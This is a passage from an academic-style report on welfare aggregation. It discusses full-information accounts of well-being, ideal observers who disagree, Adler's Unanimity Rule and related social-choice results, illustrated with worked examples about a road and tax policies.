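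The paper proposes deriving the weights from people's concern for one another. If everyone gives some positive weight to everyone else's own outcomes, society's rate of exchange between two people's gains is the geometric mean of the individuals' rates (the *n*th root of the product of all *n* rates). This excludes real sadists, who give Vera's good a negative weight. It does cover people who are merely callous, and the paper acknowledges that society's weights would then reflect their prejudices. Suppose all twenty onlookers count Vera's gains and losses at a hundredth of anybody else's, while Vera counts everyone equally. Her weight is then about one eightieth of anyone else's. Her preferences still decide matters that affect only her, but a new road that leaves her 10 units worse off and one onlooker 1 unit better off would go ahead.

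A judge who refuses to count some preferences must also give up the Pareto condition. In an example from the paper, Tess cares equally about herself, Umar and Will. Umar and Will each give full weight to themselves and Tess, but only an eighth to each other. Now suppose a plan, which is not in the paper, takes 1.1 from Tess and gives each of the men 1.

| | Weight on Tess | Weight on Umar | Weight on Will | Value of the plan |
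|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tess's view | 1 | 1 | 1 | +0.9 |
| Umar's view | 1 | 1 | ⅛ | +0.025 |
| Will's view | 1 | ⅛ | 1 | +0.025 |
| Society | 1 | ½ | ½ | −0.1 |

All three want the plan, including Tess, who is willing to make a sacrifice for it, but society rejects it. This violates even the weak Pareto condition, which seemed undemanding when it first came up. The paper replies that many people find the condition less compelling once preferences about others are involved, and the example of the twenty sadists makes that easy to understand. But Tess is being generous, and a judge who rejects her sacrifice isn't obviously representing her better than one who accepts it.

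Keeping the Pareto condition also has a drawback. The paper cites a 2026 result by Maya Eden and Paolo Piacquadio, in a model where people care about everyone's consumption as well as their own. If society's welfare rises in that model whenever any individual's total utility does, society's ranking depends almost entirely on what people want for one another and hardly at all on what they want for themselves.

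## A sheltered life and a worldly one: whether one judge can know both from the inside

Miriam has lived all her life in a religious farming community that keeps out television, newspapers and most visitors. Her contentment depends partly on never having seen what she has given up. Oscar is a foreign correspondent who has lived in nine countries and enjoys each new place partly by comparing it with the others. The county is considering a road through Miriam's valley. She opposes it with strength 6, and Oscar, who would love to spend his summers there, favours it with strength 5. The sum is −1, so a preference utilitarian would not build the road.

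Neither preference is malicious, so the judge has no reason to leave either out. But it has to get their strengths right, and a judge who put Miriam's objection at 4 would build the road. If the judge can get the strengths right only by knowing both lives from the inside, it must know what it is like to have known only the valley, while also knowing nine countries.

### What people would want if they knew everything

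Philosophers first studied this problem in connection with one person's own good. The simplest view that bases a person's good on her desires is that whatever she wants is good for her. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, gives the obvious counterexample of someone who wants a strong drug without knowing its long-term effects. *Full-information accounts* say instead that what is good for a person is what she would want if she were fully informed. David Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, traces the idea to John Stuart Mill's test of asking people who are fully acquainted with both options, and he lists Hare among its later supporters. (This is not the Sobel who discussed archangels at the wheel.)

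To make a fully informed choice between two films, a person needs to know about both and be able to understand what she knows. Shemmer points out that she also needs to know what effect each film would have on her, which she can learn only by watching them. To choose between two lives in this way, she apparently has to live both.

By then she may have changed a good deal. If an uneducated labourer's informed self has discovered the joy of proving theorems and wants to tackle a hard one, that doesn't show that the labourer himself would benefit from trying. Railton avoids this problem because his account considers what the informed self would want for the *actual* self. An informed Miriam who has come to love jazz clubs could still advise the actual Miriam to stay on the farm, and even never to find out about jazz.

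Shemmer asks what standard the informed self should use when it adapts its own wishes in this way. Calling it benevolent would be circular, because that means it wants what is good for the actual self, which is what the account was meant to explain. Shemmer suggests a weaker condition, that the actual self could in principle reasonably accept the advice, if only through someone she has good reason to trust. In one example, the informed self undergoes a religious conversion that its information allows but doesn't require, and it wants the actual self to convert too. That wish doesn't settle what is good for the actual self, who may have no reason to follow. An informed Miriam who lost her faith in the same way would have no better claim to speak for the actual Miriam.

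### Reading about a life and living it

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the approach is unworkable because nobody could become informed in the way it requires. He considered two ways someone might try.

One way to inform someone about both lives is to give her a complete and accurate report of each. But some experiences teach us things we couldn't have learned from a description. A reader also brings her own outlook to the report. Miriam could understand every sentence about a night out in Lagos and still imagine mostly noise. A longer report wouldn't help much, because she would read it with the same sensibilities. Oscar, reading about a harvest supper in the valley, would probably picture a pleasant holiday, which isn't what the supper is to Miriam.

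The alternative is to have the judge live each life. If she keeps her memories as she goes from one to the next, the order matters. In Sobel's example, someone who has already had several kisses can't find out what another would have been like as her first. The same problem affects all of Miriam's life, because anyone who lives it after Oscar's already knows things Miriam doesn't. Living Miriam's life first can also change how the judge experiences Oscar's, since after decades in the valley she might find airports thrilling or unbearable.

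The following figures, invented for this case, show how order could change the verdict on the road.

| How the judge learns of the two lives | Miriam's objection | Oscar's wish | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| As each of them actually feels | −6 | +5 | −1 |
| Oscar's life, then Miriam's | −3 | +5 | +2 |
| Miriam's life, then Oscar's | −6 | +4 | −2 |

In the second row, the judge already knows what will come down the road and fears it less than Miriam does. In the third row, the judge remembers the quiet and wants the road less than Oscar does. The verdict in the third row happens to be correct, although one of the preference strengths is wrong.

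Ice-cream tasters face a mild version of this problem, so they cleanse the palate between flavours. Sobel's *amnesia* model similarly clears the judge's memory before each life. She forgets everything, lives as Miriam, forgets that life, lives as Oscar, and finally regains all her memories and compares the two lives. While she is living each life, she experiences it exactly as Miriam or Oscar would.

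The difficulty comes when the judge's memories return. Bramble's *From Valuing to Value*, a review of Sobel's 2016 book of the same title, quotes Sobel's doubts about uniting the experience of so many lives in "a single consciousness". An adult may remember how excited she was waiting for Father Christmas, but she can't feel that excitement again now that she knows he isn't real. Likewise, once its other memories are restored, the judge can remember Miriam's peace of mind but can't feel it again. It may pity or envy her, and either reaction could distort its estimate of how much she minds about the road. If it remembers perfectly that she minded with strength 6, its estimate will be right, but someone could have told it that number without its ever experiencing her life.

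Sobel also suggested that a being with so much experience might go mad, or might find the life of its actual self too poor to be worth living. These worries seem less serious for the archangel, which has no human weaknesses. But Miriam's innocence is still a problem for the archangel, because more memory and intelligence only take a judge further from her state of mind.

### An adviser with no character of its own

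Connie Rosati, another American philosopher, published a related argument in 1995 in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*. According to Norlin (1995), whose review has the same title, she contrasts choosing a life with choosing between licorice and peach ice cream. Eating licorice ice cream doesn't give you new tastes, but someone choosing between being sensitive to other people's feelings and being stubbornly blind to them is also choosing which sensibilities to develop. A normal person must already be a certain sort of person to appreciate either life fully. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so "chameleon-like" that it would have no personality left on which to base a preference.

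Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that we have trouble imagining such an adviser, not that one is impossible. Shemmer finds the argument more convincing. In Shemmer's summary, Rosati and Sobel both argue that to compare experiences from conflicting points of view, the informed self would have to occupy those points of view simultaneously, which nobody can do.

A judge may not need to experience both lives simultaneously to compare them. We can say whether we prefer licorice or peach without tasting them at the same moment. But we still have the palate that enjoyed the licorice when we taste the peach, while a judge who has been both Miriam and Oscar no longer has the outlook that made Miriam's life good to live, and has to rely on memory.

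Even someone who could appreciate both lives might have no fixed standard for comparing them. Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* describes a person considering marriage who knows that she will prefer being unmarried if she marries, and prefer being married if she doesn't. Complete information about both futures wouldn't settle which preference she should go by.

Rosati also doubts that the informed self has any authority over the actual one. A tactless woman's informed self, acting as her adviser, must empathize with her friends to understand how she makes them feel. If the woman lacks empathy herself, she may not care what this adviser wants for her, just as someone who hates chocolate doesn't have to order chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would. Shemmer reports that Rosati isn't sure how strong this objection is. She allows that we can give the informed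 self authority as long as it addresses the concerns that made us want a wider view, but Miriam doesn't meet this condition because she has never wanted one.

Rosati also complains that full-information accounts identify a person with her current motives, although her ideals may conflict with them. Miriam might long for a radio and also want to be someone who doesn't long for one. Beaulieu answers in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that we can count ideals among a person's motives. This seems right, and it probably strengthens Miriam's objection to the road.

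Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments apply only to *full* information. An account based on everything a person is capable of knowing would avoid them. Miriam could learn how many cars to expect, how loud they are and what happened to other valleys, and stop before she learned anything that would make her a different sort of person. Many people would consider this a sensible way to consult her, but it gives up the single, all-inclusive perspective that an archangel was supposed to have.

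### From one person's lives to many people's

A judge of many people has to compare more lives than someone judging only her own possible lives, and some of those lives differ more from each other. The judge can experience two lives in only two orders, but ten lives in 3,628,800, and if it keeps its memories, only the first life in any order is free from the influence of the others. Adler raises a problem about identity for Harsanyi's observer. If a person has features that affect her welfare and that the observer can't acquire while remaining the same individual, the observer can't fully identify with her. Miriam would still be Miriam in any life she might lead herself, but she might not be in Oscar's.

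Rosati's point about the chameleon, however, becomes less worrying. Someone who wants to know which life would be better for her needs an adviser with a view about that. Hare's archangel only has to decide about a road, so it needs to know how strongly Miriam and Oscar feel, not whose life is better. It might help if the archangel had no tastes of its own to add to theirs. But Hare also wanted it to compare the two preferences by having both, as the motorist was supposed to do with the cyclist's. If Miriam's objection depends on an outlook that the archangel loses when it takes on Oscar's, it can't have both preferences at once, as the comparison requires.

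The authority objection changes too. We don't normally expect a moral verdict to appeal to everyone it affects, so the fact that Miriam doesn't care what an archangel would say doesn't show that the archangel is wrong about the road. She could still complain that the archangel hasn't represented her if it counted what a well-travelled Miriam would want and ignored what she actually wants.

In a postscript for his 2016 book, Sobel became more hopeful about his own problem. Bramble reports that Sobel now thinks a series of comparisons between two lives at a time might be enough, without comparing every life with every other. This suggests that a judge of many people could work along a chain, comparing Miriam with a neighbour who sometimes goes to town, then the neighbour with a shopkeeper there, and so on until reaching Oscar. No step would require the judge to combine very different outlooks.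 A chain of 21 people needs 20 comparisons, whereas comparing every pair takes 210.

Small errors can build up along a chain. If the judge overestimated each person's preferences by 5 per cent relative to the previous person's, then after twenty steps it would overestimate Oscar's by a factor of 1.05²⁰, or about 2.65. His wish for the road would look like more than 13 instead of 5. Errors in both directions would partly cancel out. Bramble doubts that a series of such comparisons could produce even a reasonably detailed ranking of one person's possible lives.

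Sobel also considers measuring each life separately, by the share of the person's preferences that it satisfies, for example 74 per cent. This removes the need to compare lives. Bramble objects that people's preferences about their own lives are hardly well informed if, like Miriam, they know nothing about the alternatives. The percentages also don't show a judge of many people whose unmet wants are stronger if, say, Miriam has few wants and the valley meets nearly all of them, while Oscar wants a great deal and gets half of it. Comparing people by these percentages gives everybody's full range equal weight, as the scale from 0 to 1 does in relative utilitarianism.

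### Why inform anyone at all?

The philosopher David Enoch objected in 2005 that those who base a person's good on her desires have no good reason to use informed desires instead of actual ones. As Sobel explains, Enoch compares informing someone with putting a new battery in a watch. Replacing the battery makes sense because the watch is supposed to track the time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, any reading would be right and the battery wouldn't matter. Likewise, if a person's desires determine what is good for her, Enoch sees no reason to improve them first, unless we secretly believe there is already a right answer for them to track.

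Enoch thinks that giving more plausible results isn't enough to justify a theory based on informed desires, because many different theories could be made to fit the same results. Nor does he think the theory is supported by people's habit of looking for information before they trust their desires, since they may do this because they believe information helps them discover what is really good. He concedes that his argument doesn't count against someone who openly proposes to revise our ordinary ideas about value, and Sobel remarks that many supporters of informed desires were proposing exactly that.

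Sobel's main answer is that a desire based on a false picture isn't really for the thing as it is. He borrows a phrase from the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who wrote of a "perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual", of what getting the thing would be like. The information helps the person see a fact about what the option is like, not about its value. Sobel also doubts that anybody chose full information to rig the results, because it is so hard to know what a fully informed person would want. Enoch replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

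Sobel's answer works well for Miriam's neighbour, who opposes the road because he thinks it will have six lanes when it will have two, but it is harder to apply to Miriam. If we show her the outside world so that she can judge the road accurately, she may lose her accurate sense of the life that the road would disturb. Sobel himself says that an idealisation loses this justification to the extent that it can't provide the perfect forecast, and his 1994 paper gives reasons to think that it often can't.

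Enoch's question is easier to answer for the archangel, at least about its own knowledge. Miriam's and Oscar's preferences don't depend on what the archangel thinks of them. It has to track them as a watch tracks the time, so informing it needs no special defence. The question returns if the archangel also corrects the preferences it finds. It also arises for Firth's observer, because on Firth's view the observer's reaction makes an act right.

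### How could we know what the judge would say?

Critics often object that an omniscient judge's verdicts are no use to us if nobody can take up its point of view. Kawall replies that we only have to predict the verdicts, and we can do that without sharing the judge's point of view, just as we can predict how a bat will react without having its sonar. The predictions don't have to be certain. We can be confident that an ideal observer would react badly to torture, and although its reaction to a white lie might conceivably depend on the weather on a planet of Alpha Centauri, we have no reason to think so. Kawall adds that ideal observer theories are meant to explain what makes acts right, not to have us deliberate by pretending to be omniscient. We can deliberate by ordinary methods, such as talking to other people, who may notice a bias that we can't see in ourselves.

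This defence seems convincing where there is a verdict to predict and the relevant facts are familiar. It fails if Sobel is right that no single mind could combine the lives in question, because then there is no such judge and no verdict to predict. The road case is also harder than the torture case, since much depends on whether Miriam's objection has strength 6 or 4.

Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, argues that the problem is more basic than prediction. A man is miserable in a foreign country and turns on the radio, unaware of a music festival near his flat. Would his informed self want him to go to it? If we can't tell without already knowing that music is good for him, the account is circular. If we can tell from his present tastes, what is good for him depends on his state of mind, which Railton wanted to avoid. If we go by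 the tastes he would have once informed, the answer doesn't motivate a man who now feels nothing for music.

The argument may skip a step in the first two cases. The informed self could have a definite preference even if we had no way to discover it. And Railton wants a person's good to be independent of her *opinions* about it, but it could still depend on what she likes. Sobel in effect answers the last point with the parent's plea to "try it, you might like it". If I would love butter pecan ice cream, that connects it with me, even if I don't want any now. Zhuang's objection is stronger when trying something has a downside that can't be undone. Miriam can't go back to not having seen the city, whereas the man can leave the festival after ten minutes if he is bored.

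### Knowing how much someone minds

If we can predict the behaviour of Kawall's bat without knowing what it is like to be a bat, perhaps the archangel can still know how strongly Miriam objects without knowing what it is like to be Miriam. A nurse who has never had a cluster headache can know that patients would give up almost anything to stop one, and will rightly treat them before someone with a sprained ankle. She has *propositional* knowledge, which she could state in words or numbers. The patients also have *experiential* knowledge, which comes from having had the headache.

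Philosophers disagree about what experience adds. Frank Jackson imagined a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has never seen red. She seems to learn something when she first sees it. David Lewis thought that she gains no new fact, only the ability to do things like imagine and recognise red. If Lewis is right, a judge who has never been innocent in Miriam's way could still know every fact about her. If he is wrong, Firth's observer has a problem, because it has to picture all the facts vividly at once, including Miriam's ignorance and Oscar's knowledge.

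Propositional knowledge seems to be enough for recording preferences. The judge can write down both −6 and +5, even though nobody could live both lives at once. Knowing about Miriam's preference may even serve the judge better than reliving her days, because she hardly ever thinks about roads. Like the cyclist in the shop, she has a strong preference that she seldom feels, and its strength shows mainly in what she would give up to keep the road away.

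Hare can't be satisfied with this, because he also relied on experience to make the judge care about Miriam's preference and to put it on the same scale as Oscar's. But vivid knowledge doesn't guarantee concern, as the case of the vindictive observer showed. As for the scale, Greaves and Lederman allow that some facts about who wants something more may be basic. If there are such facts about Miriam and Oscar, the archangel can know them without having lived either life. If there are none, Hare's substitute was to have the judge relive both lives, which works worst for this pair.

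Propositional knowledge has its own limit, because it can't settle what Miriam would want if she were informed. David Velleman pointed out in 1988 that nobody can know everything, so a person would have to change a great deal before she could, and there may be many ways to change her. Suppose Miriam would still oppose the road with strength 6 if she learned about the world slowly from a trusted aunt, but would favour it with strength 2 if she spent a month in a city first. The sum would be −1 in the first case and +7 in the second. The archangel can know both of these facts, but it can't work out from them what Miriam would want if she "knew everything".

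This won't matter if every reasonable way of informing her leaves her objection above 5, because the verdict on the road will be the same. Otherwise the judge has to choose how to inform her, and that choice partly determines what she wants. The judge could use her actual objection instead, but it would then have to count any mistakes she has made about the road.

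## Informed judges who disagree about taxation and about whose life is better

Suppose two judges, Sarah and Hugo, are impartial and fully informed, including about what people want and how much they want it. They agree about how well off people would be under two tax systems. The figures are for a typical person in each half of the population.

| | Worse-off half | Better-off half | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
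| Low taxes | 3 | 11 | 14 |
| Heavy redistribution | 6 | 6 | 12 |

Sarah cares a great deal about equality, so she prefers heavy redistribution even though she accepts that it lowers total well-being. Hugo prefers low taxes because they lead to higher total well-being. Sarah comes from Adler's paper, but Hugo and the figures were added for this report.

Hare would tell both judges to set their ideals aside and add up people's preferences, weighted by strength. They would then agree, but only because they had accepted that adding is the right way to combine preferences, which Sarah denies.

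### Must ideal judges agree?

Firth defines a right act as one that every ideal observer would approve of. If Sarah and Hugo both qualify, heavy redistribution isn't right, because Hugo wouldn't approve of it, and low taxes aren't right either, because Sarah wouldn't. The definition is much more useful if ideal observers agree. Adler lists Firth among the philosophers who expect them to, and Brandt among those who don't. The expectation has some appeal, since Firth's observers lack the ignorance and bias that cause so many moral disagreements, but Sarah and Hugo lack them too and still disagree about taxation.

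In the 1990s, Michael Smith argued that fully rational people have desires they can justify, and that a justification must be one other people could also recognize. Suppose Sarah and Hugo both have such desires, know all the same facts, and know this about each other. Sarah notices that Hugo, who reasons as well as she does from the same information, still prefers low taxes, though she doesn't. It seems to follow that she can't justify her preference to him, so at least one of them isn't fully rational.

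Adler replies that this depends on what counts as a justification. One person might prefer Renaissance painting because it fits values she has had since childhood, and another might prefer modern painting for the same kind of reason. Each can understand the other's justification without coming to share the preference. Smith's argument works only if a justification must not refer to the person who gives it, and the idea of rationality doesn't clearly rule out such references. In a tradition that goes back to Hume and that most economists follow, preferences are rational if they are coherent, so someone could rationally prefer to eat a saucer of mud.

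Informed judges can disagree even when they are impartial. Sarah can ignore her own position in society and still say that she favours equality because it fits the deepest values that she and her parents have always held. Smith could answer that rationality will turn out to require agreement, and that we don't yet fully understand what "rational" refers to, just as people once used the word "water" without knowing that water is H₂O. Adler thinks people can reasonably believe or deny this.

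Smith sometimes suggested that there would be no moral facts if fully rational people didn't agree. Anyone sure that there are moral facts would then have to expect agreement. But hardly anyone outside philosophy finds it obvious that moral facts require such agreement, and people keep making moral claims while they disagree about morality. Adler also points out that some moral facts could come from judges who disagree, given a suitable rule for combining their views.

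A relativist could secure agreement less ambitiously by letting each community have its own moral facts and counting only communities whose members would agree when informed and impartial. Smith objected that what people would want after reflection would then depend on the desires they happened to start with, which he called "entirely arbitrary". Another less ambitious approach is to admit only human judges and look for evidence that informed, impartial humans agree because of their shared biology. Whether they do is an empirical question that would not be easy to settle.

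### Smith's second attempt

Smith has since given up his original argument. Smith (2024) explains in *Rethinking the Moral Problem* that he needed every *possible* ideal reasoner to agree, and he had hoped that good moral argument would bring this about. Agreement among all actual people wouldn't have been enough, because even if everyone happened to want only pleasure, people in another possible world might all want something else.

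His counterexample involves two imaginary philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, whose names recall Peter Singer and T. M. Scanlon. Each adjusts principles and judgements until they fit together, and carefully considers and rejects the other's premises. Shinger ends up a utilitarian and Shcanlon doesn't. At most one of them started from credible premises, but we would need to know what is really desirable to say which. We were supposed to learn that from the agreement of ideal reasoners, so the argument is circular.

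Smith now starts from what it is to be an agent. We can rank agents by how well they learn about the world and act on their reasons, much as we can rank parasites by how well they live off their hosts. The best agents do this *robustly*, meaning they would still do it in somewhat different circumstances. Both other people and an agent's own later self can get in his way. Ideal agents are therefore more secure if they all want everyone to have the abilities agents need, and all want not to interfere with anyone's use of those abilities. Smith concludes that every possible ideal agent has these two desires.

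A sceptic will probably question the step from "agents would be more secure if they all had these desires" to "an agent who lacks them is open to criticism". Even if the step is sound, it establishes less agreement than Smith first argued for, as he says himself. Heavy taxation helps some people to develop their abilities but interferes with what others wanted to do with their money. An ideal agent has to weigh the desire to help against the desire not to interfere, according to their strengths. Sarah and Hugo could each have both desires, balance them differently, and still disagree about tax.

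### What a rule for combining judges has to do

If the judges may disagree, we need a rule that turns their rankings into one moral ranking. Adler allows two options to be *incomparable*, both in the judges' rankings and in the final one, which means that neither option is better and they aren't equally good. But rankings must be transitive. If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A must be at least as good as C.

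The rule has to cover every combination of rankings that ideal judges could have, not only the one they actually have. On this kind of theory, the judges' preferences *make* options better or worse, so the rule resembles a law of nature. For example, the law that salt dissolves in water also applies to what would happen if salt that never gets wet were put in water.

Adler then proposes four main conditions.

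- **Weak Pareto.** If every judge strictly prefers one option to another, that option is better. The judges can't all be wrong, because there is no further moral fact for them to be wrong about.
- **Intermediate Pareto.** If every judge ranks one option at least as high as another, it is at least as good. Suppose Sarah prefers *x* to *y* and everyone else is indifferent. No judge thinks that *x* is worse or that the two are incomparable, so the final ranking shouldn't imply either.
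- **Equal weight** (Anonymity). If two judges swapped rankings, the result would stay the same. A judge with special expertise might deserve more weight if the judges were only evidence of what is right, but here their preferences constitute it.
- **Independence.** How two options compare depends only on how each judge ranks those two.

Adler doesn't assume the stronger principle that an option is better whenever some judges prefer it and none prefers the alternative. The principle sounds reasonable, but it isn't part of the basic idea that the judges' preferences make the moral facts. It follows from the other conditions anyway.

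### A majority that goes round in a circle

Combining the judges' preferences by majority vote meets all four conditions, but it can go wrong when there is a third policy and a third judge. Suppose the third policy is moderate taxes that pay for public services, which gives the worse-off half 5 and the better-off half 10, for a total of 15. The third judge, Nadia, cares most about letting people make their own choices. She likes low taxes best, but if the government must take people's money, she would rather it handed out cash than decided which services to provide.

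| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarah (equality) | Redistribution | Services | Low taxes |
| Hugo (total) | Services | Low taxes | Redistribution |
| Nadia (choice) | Low taxes | Redistribution | Services |

Sarah and Nadia prefer redistribution to services, and Sarah and Hugo prefer services to low taxes. If majorities decide, redistribution is better than services and services are better than low taxes, so redistribution should be better than low taxes. But Hugo and Nadia prefer low taxes to redistribution, so the majority's ranking is cyclical even though each judge's ranking is consistent.

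The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the trouble extends beyond majority vote. He considered rules that combine at least two people's rankings of three or more options into one complete, transitive ranking, whatever the individual rankings are. If such a rule also satisfies weak Pareto and Independence, it has a dictator, a person whose strict preferences always decide the outcome. The economist John Weymark showed in 1984 that we can avoid the dictator if we let the final ranking leave some pairs of options unranked.

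Adler applies this to moral judges. He proves that if there are more than two options and the judges can agree and disagree in any pattern, only one rule satisfies the four conditions. This is the **Unanimity Rule**, under which one option is at least as good as another if and only if *every* judge ranks it at least as high.

### Why nothing less than unanimity will do

The main idea of the proof is that if a large majority could overrule a small minority, smaller and smaller majorities could do so too. Suppose there are ten judges, and any nine can overrule the tenth. Judge 1 ranks three options *y*, *z*, *x*. Judge 2 ranks them *z*, *x*, *y*. The other eight rank them *x*, *y*, *z*.

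1. Everyone except judge 1 prefers *x* to *y*, so *x* is better than *y*.
2. Everyone except judge 2 prefers *y* to *z*, so *y* is better than *z*.
3. By transitivity, *x* is better than *z*, although judges 1 and 2 both prefer *z*.

By Independence, only the judges' rankings of *x* and *z* matter for the last verdict. Eight judges can therefore overrule two. If we repeat the argument with an eight and a nine, seven can overrule three, and further repetitions bring the number down to six and then five. But if any five judges can overrule the other five, the other five can also overrule them, and one option would be both better and worse than another. So nine judges can't overrule one. (The full proof also shows that a group with this power over one pair of options has it over every pair.)

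The rule also cannot treat disputed options as equally good. Suppose redistribution and low taxes counted as equal because the judges disagree about them. Now add an extra public holiday to redistribution. All three judges like the holiday, but not enough to change anyone's mind about low taxes. The judges still disagree, so redistribution with the holiday would also be equal to low taxes. It would then have to be equal to redistribution without the holiday, which every judge thinks is worse.

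The next table shows what the rule leaves us with.

| Comparison | Judges in favour of the first | Majority vote | Unanimity Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redistribution or services | Sarah, Nadia | Redistribution | Incomparable |
| Services or low taxes | Sarah, Hugo | Services | Incomparable |
| Low taxes or redistribution | Hugo, Nadia | Low taxes | Incomparable |
| Redistribution with or without the holiday | All three | With | With |

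A government that follows the Unanimity Rule should not choose redistribution without the holiday, because a better policy is available. It may choose any of the other three policies, since none of the available policies is better than they are. This excludes one policy but does not settle the original dispute about tax. Replacing two of the judges with copies of Hugo, or adding a thousand judges who agreed with him, wouldn't settle it as long as Sarah remained.

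Smith wanted agreement among judges to follow from a demanding idea of rationality. Adler notes the irony that he starts from the opposite assumption, that judges may disagree in any way at all, and finds that options are morally comparable only where the judges broadly agree. He also tried replacing intermediate Pareto with a weaker condition that applies only when all the judges are indifferent. This allows a few more rules, but none of them compares options on which two judges have opposite strict preferences.

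### Narrower disagreements

Some disagreements between ideal judges seem impossible. If three options differ only in that they involve torturing no babies, ten babies and 100,000 babies, it is hard to believe that an informed, impartial judge would prefer the last. It is much easier to imagine such judges ranking the options in any order if the choice is between injuring a group of people, depriving them of liberty and causing them pain.

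Majority vote produces a consistent ranking when the possible disagreements are limited enough. Suppose the options are tax rates of 20, 40 and 60 per cent, and each judge has a favourite and likes the other rates less the further they are from it on either side. With an odd number of judges, the majority's ranking is always transitive. If there are only two options, no circle can arise.

Adler adds a fifth condition that takes most of this away. If the judges' rankings form the same pattern in two sets of options, the moral ranking must also form the same pattern in both, because only the judges' preferences should matter, not what the options are about. Suppose that for any three tax rates, we can find three other options on which every pattern of disagreement is possible. The Unanimity Rule is the only rule available for those options, so we must also use it for the tax rates, even though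 a majority vote would have worked for them.

One might reject the fifth condition. Majority vote could be a good way to set tax rates but a bad way to weigh liberty against pain, much as committees use different procedures for different kinds of business. But anyone who rejects the condition on these grounds has to explain why the judges' preferences should combine differently in the two cases. If the explanation appeals to the subject matter, moral facts no longer depend on the judges' preferences alone.

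### Giving up Independence, or counting strengths

Adler considers two further ways to avoid the Unanimity Rule. One uses only the judges' rankings but drops Independence. The best-known rule of this kind is the Borda rule, which awards points for position. With three options, a judge gives 3 points to her first choice, 2 to her second and 1 to her third. In the tax case, each policy gets one first, one second and one third place, so all three tie at 6 points.

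Now suppose Nadia moves redistribution to first place, with low taxes second and services third. Services still get 2 + 3 + 1 = 6 points, but low taxes get only 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. Services now rank above low taxes, although no judge has changed their mind about how those two compare.

Adler thinks that Independence fits how we ordinarily talk about what is morally better. If a government is choosing between a policy that makes people happier and one that gives them more liberty, it would be odd to say that the first is better only if the government is also considering a health policy. (Relative utilitarianism similarly lets other options affect a comparison, which is how the scrapyard affected the dispute over the piano.) But he allows an indirect argument against Independence. We may find it attractive at first, but reject it once we see how much incomparability it leads to when combined with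 the other conditions.

The other solution is to count how strongly each judge prefers one option to another. If Sarah cares much more about inequality than Hugo does about the total, perhaps her view should prevail. Adler is doubtful. We do say that getting rid of Ron's chronic headaches would improve his well-being more than a bigger television would. But it would be strange to say that Ron should give to Oxfam rather than Greenpeace because this makes a bigger difference to his "moral satisfaction". It would be just as strange to regulate factory farms because Phyllis, who believes in animal rights, would be more morally satisfied than Francine, who doesn't.

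These examples are convincing about satisfaction, but a moral preference can have a strength even when nobody's satisfaction is at stake. People say that murder is *much* worse than shoplifting. Sarah might also accept a loss of 2 in total well-being for the sake of equality but refuse a loss of 6, and her choices among gambles could place the policies on a scale. But we seem to lack a reason to think that one unit on Sarah's moral scale equals one on Hugo's. The archangel needed a similar common unit for two people's wishes.

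### Judges who reserve judgement

The judges discussed so far could always compare two options. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, study people who sometimes can't decide. Each person has a set of utility functions that she finds plausible, and she ranks one gamble at least as high as another only if it does at least as well on all of them.

Suppose two judges both find the following two ways of scoring three policies plausible, along with every mixture of the two.

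| | Liberty policy | Health policy | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| First scoring | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Second scoring | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

Both judges prefer either policy to neither, and both reserve judgement between the liberty policy and the health policy. The ordinary Pareto principle doesn't apply to the comparison between those two policies, because neither judge ranks either one at least as high as the other. The principle would therefore allow a planner to adopt the first scoring alone and declare the liberty policy better. That ranking would poorly represent the judges, who agree that they can't tell which policy is better.

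Kurata and Nakamura add a second principle, that the collective ranking must not place one option at least as high as another unless some individual does. The planner then has to leave liberty and health incomparable, as the judges do. If some judges prefer *x* to *y* and the rest can't decide, no judge thinks that *y* is at least as good as *x*, so the planner must not think so either.

Earlier work had shown that, under the ordinary principle, each utility function the planner uses must be a weighted sum of functions that the individuals find plausible, one from each person. Kurata and Nakamura prove a converse for their principle. If all the plausible functions agree on at least one pair of outcomes, then for every combination of functions, one from each person, the planner must have some function that is a weighted sum of them. For example, three judges who each find two functions plausible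 produce eight combinations, and the planner must have a weighted sum for each. If everyone has the same set of plausible functions, the two principles together require the planner to have that set too.

The Unanimity Rule satisfies the new principle because it ranks one option at least as high as another only when every judge does. But it can leave options incomparable even when every judge can compare them. Sarah, Hugo and Nadia have no doubts about their own rankings, yet the rule leaves all three tax policies incomparable. In Kurata and Nakamura's framework, a planner for three judges with one utility function each could rank every option by a single weighted sum. Their results concern one set of preferences at a time, so they don't involve Independence, which compares different possible sets.

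But this doesn't tell the planner which weights to use. A planner who copied Sarah, including her doubts, and ignored everyone else would satisfy both principles. To give Sarah and Hugo equal weight, the planner would again need a common unit for their moral preferences.

### Agnes and Brandon

Sarah and Hugo accepted the figures in the tax table but disagreed about what to do with them. Those figures make sense only if we can compare one person's well-being with another's. Harsanyi hoped to base such comparisons on extended preferences, which he expected informed people to share. If informed people don't share them, the judges can also disagree about the scale for comparing well-being.

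In *Aggregating extended preferences*, Greaves and Lederman (2016) introduce Agnes, who would rather be herself eating meat than be Brandon eating meat. Suppose, though the paper doesn't say so, that Brandon would rather be himself. Perhaps whoever is better off should pay more tax, which would be Agnes if she is right about their lives and Brandon if he is. We need a rule that determines who is better off from their different extended preferences and everybody else's.

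In 2012 Adler proposed using the Unanimity Rule to compare lives as well. Agnes and Brandon's lives are then incomparable, which is perhaps acceptable, but the rule makes far too many other pairs incomparable too. Greaves and Lederman start from the observation that Queen Victoria was better off than an average Roman slave. Under the rule, this would not be true if even one person's informed and rational preferences favoured the slave's life. Many people can accept that some questions about taxation have no answer, but a theory of well-being has a serious problem if it can't rank Queen Victoria above a Roman slave.

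How often the rule fails depends on whose preferences count. It almost always fails if we include every extended preference that anyone could rationally have. If rationality requires only coherence, the reverse of any coherent ranking is also rational, so for every possible person who prefers one life to another, there is a possible person with the opposite preference.

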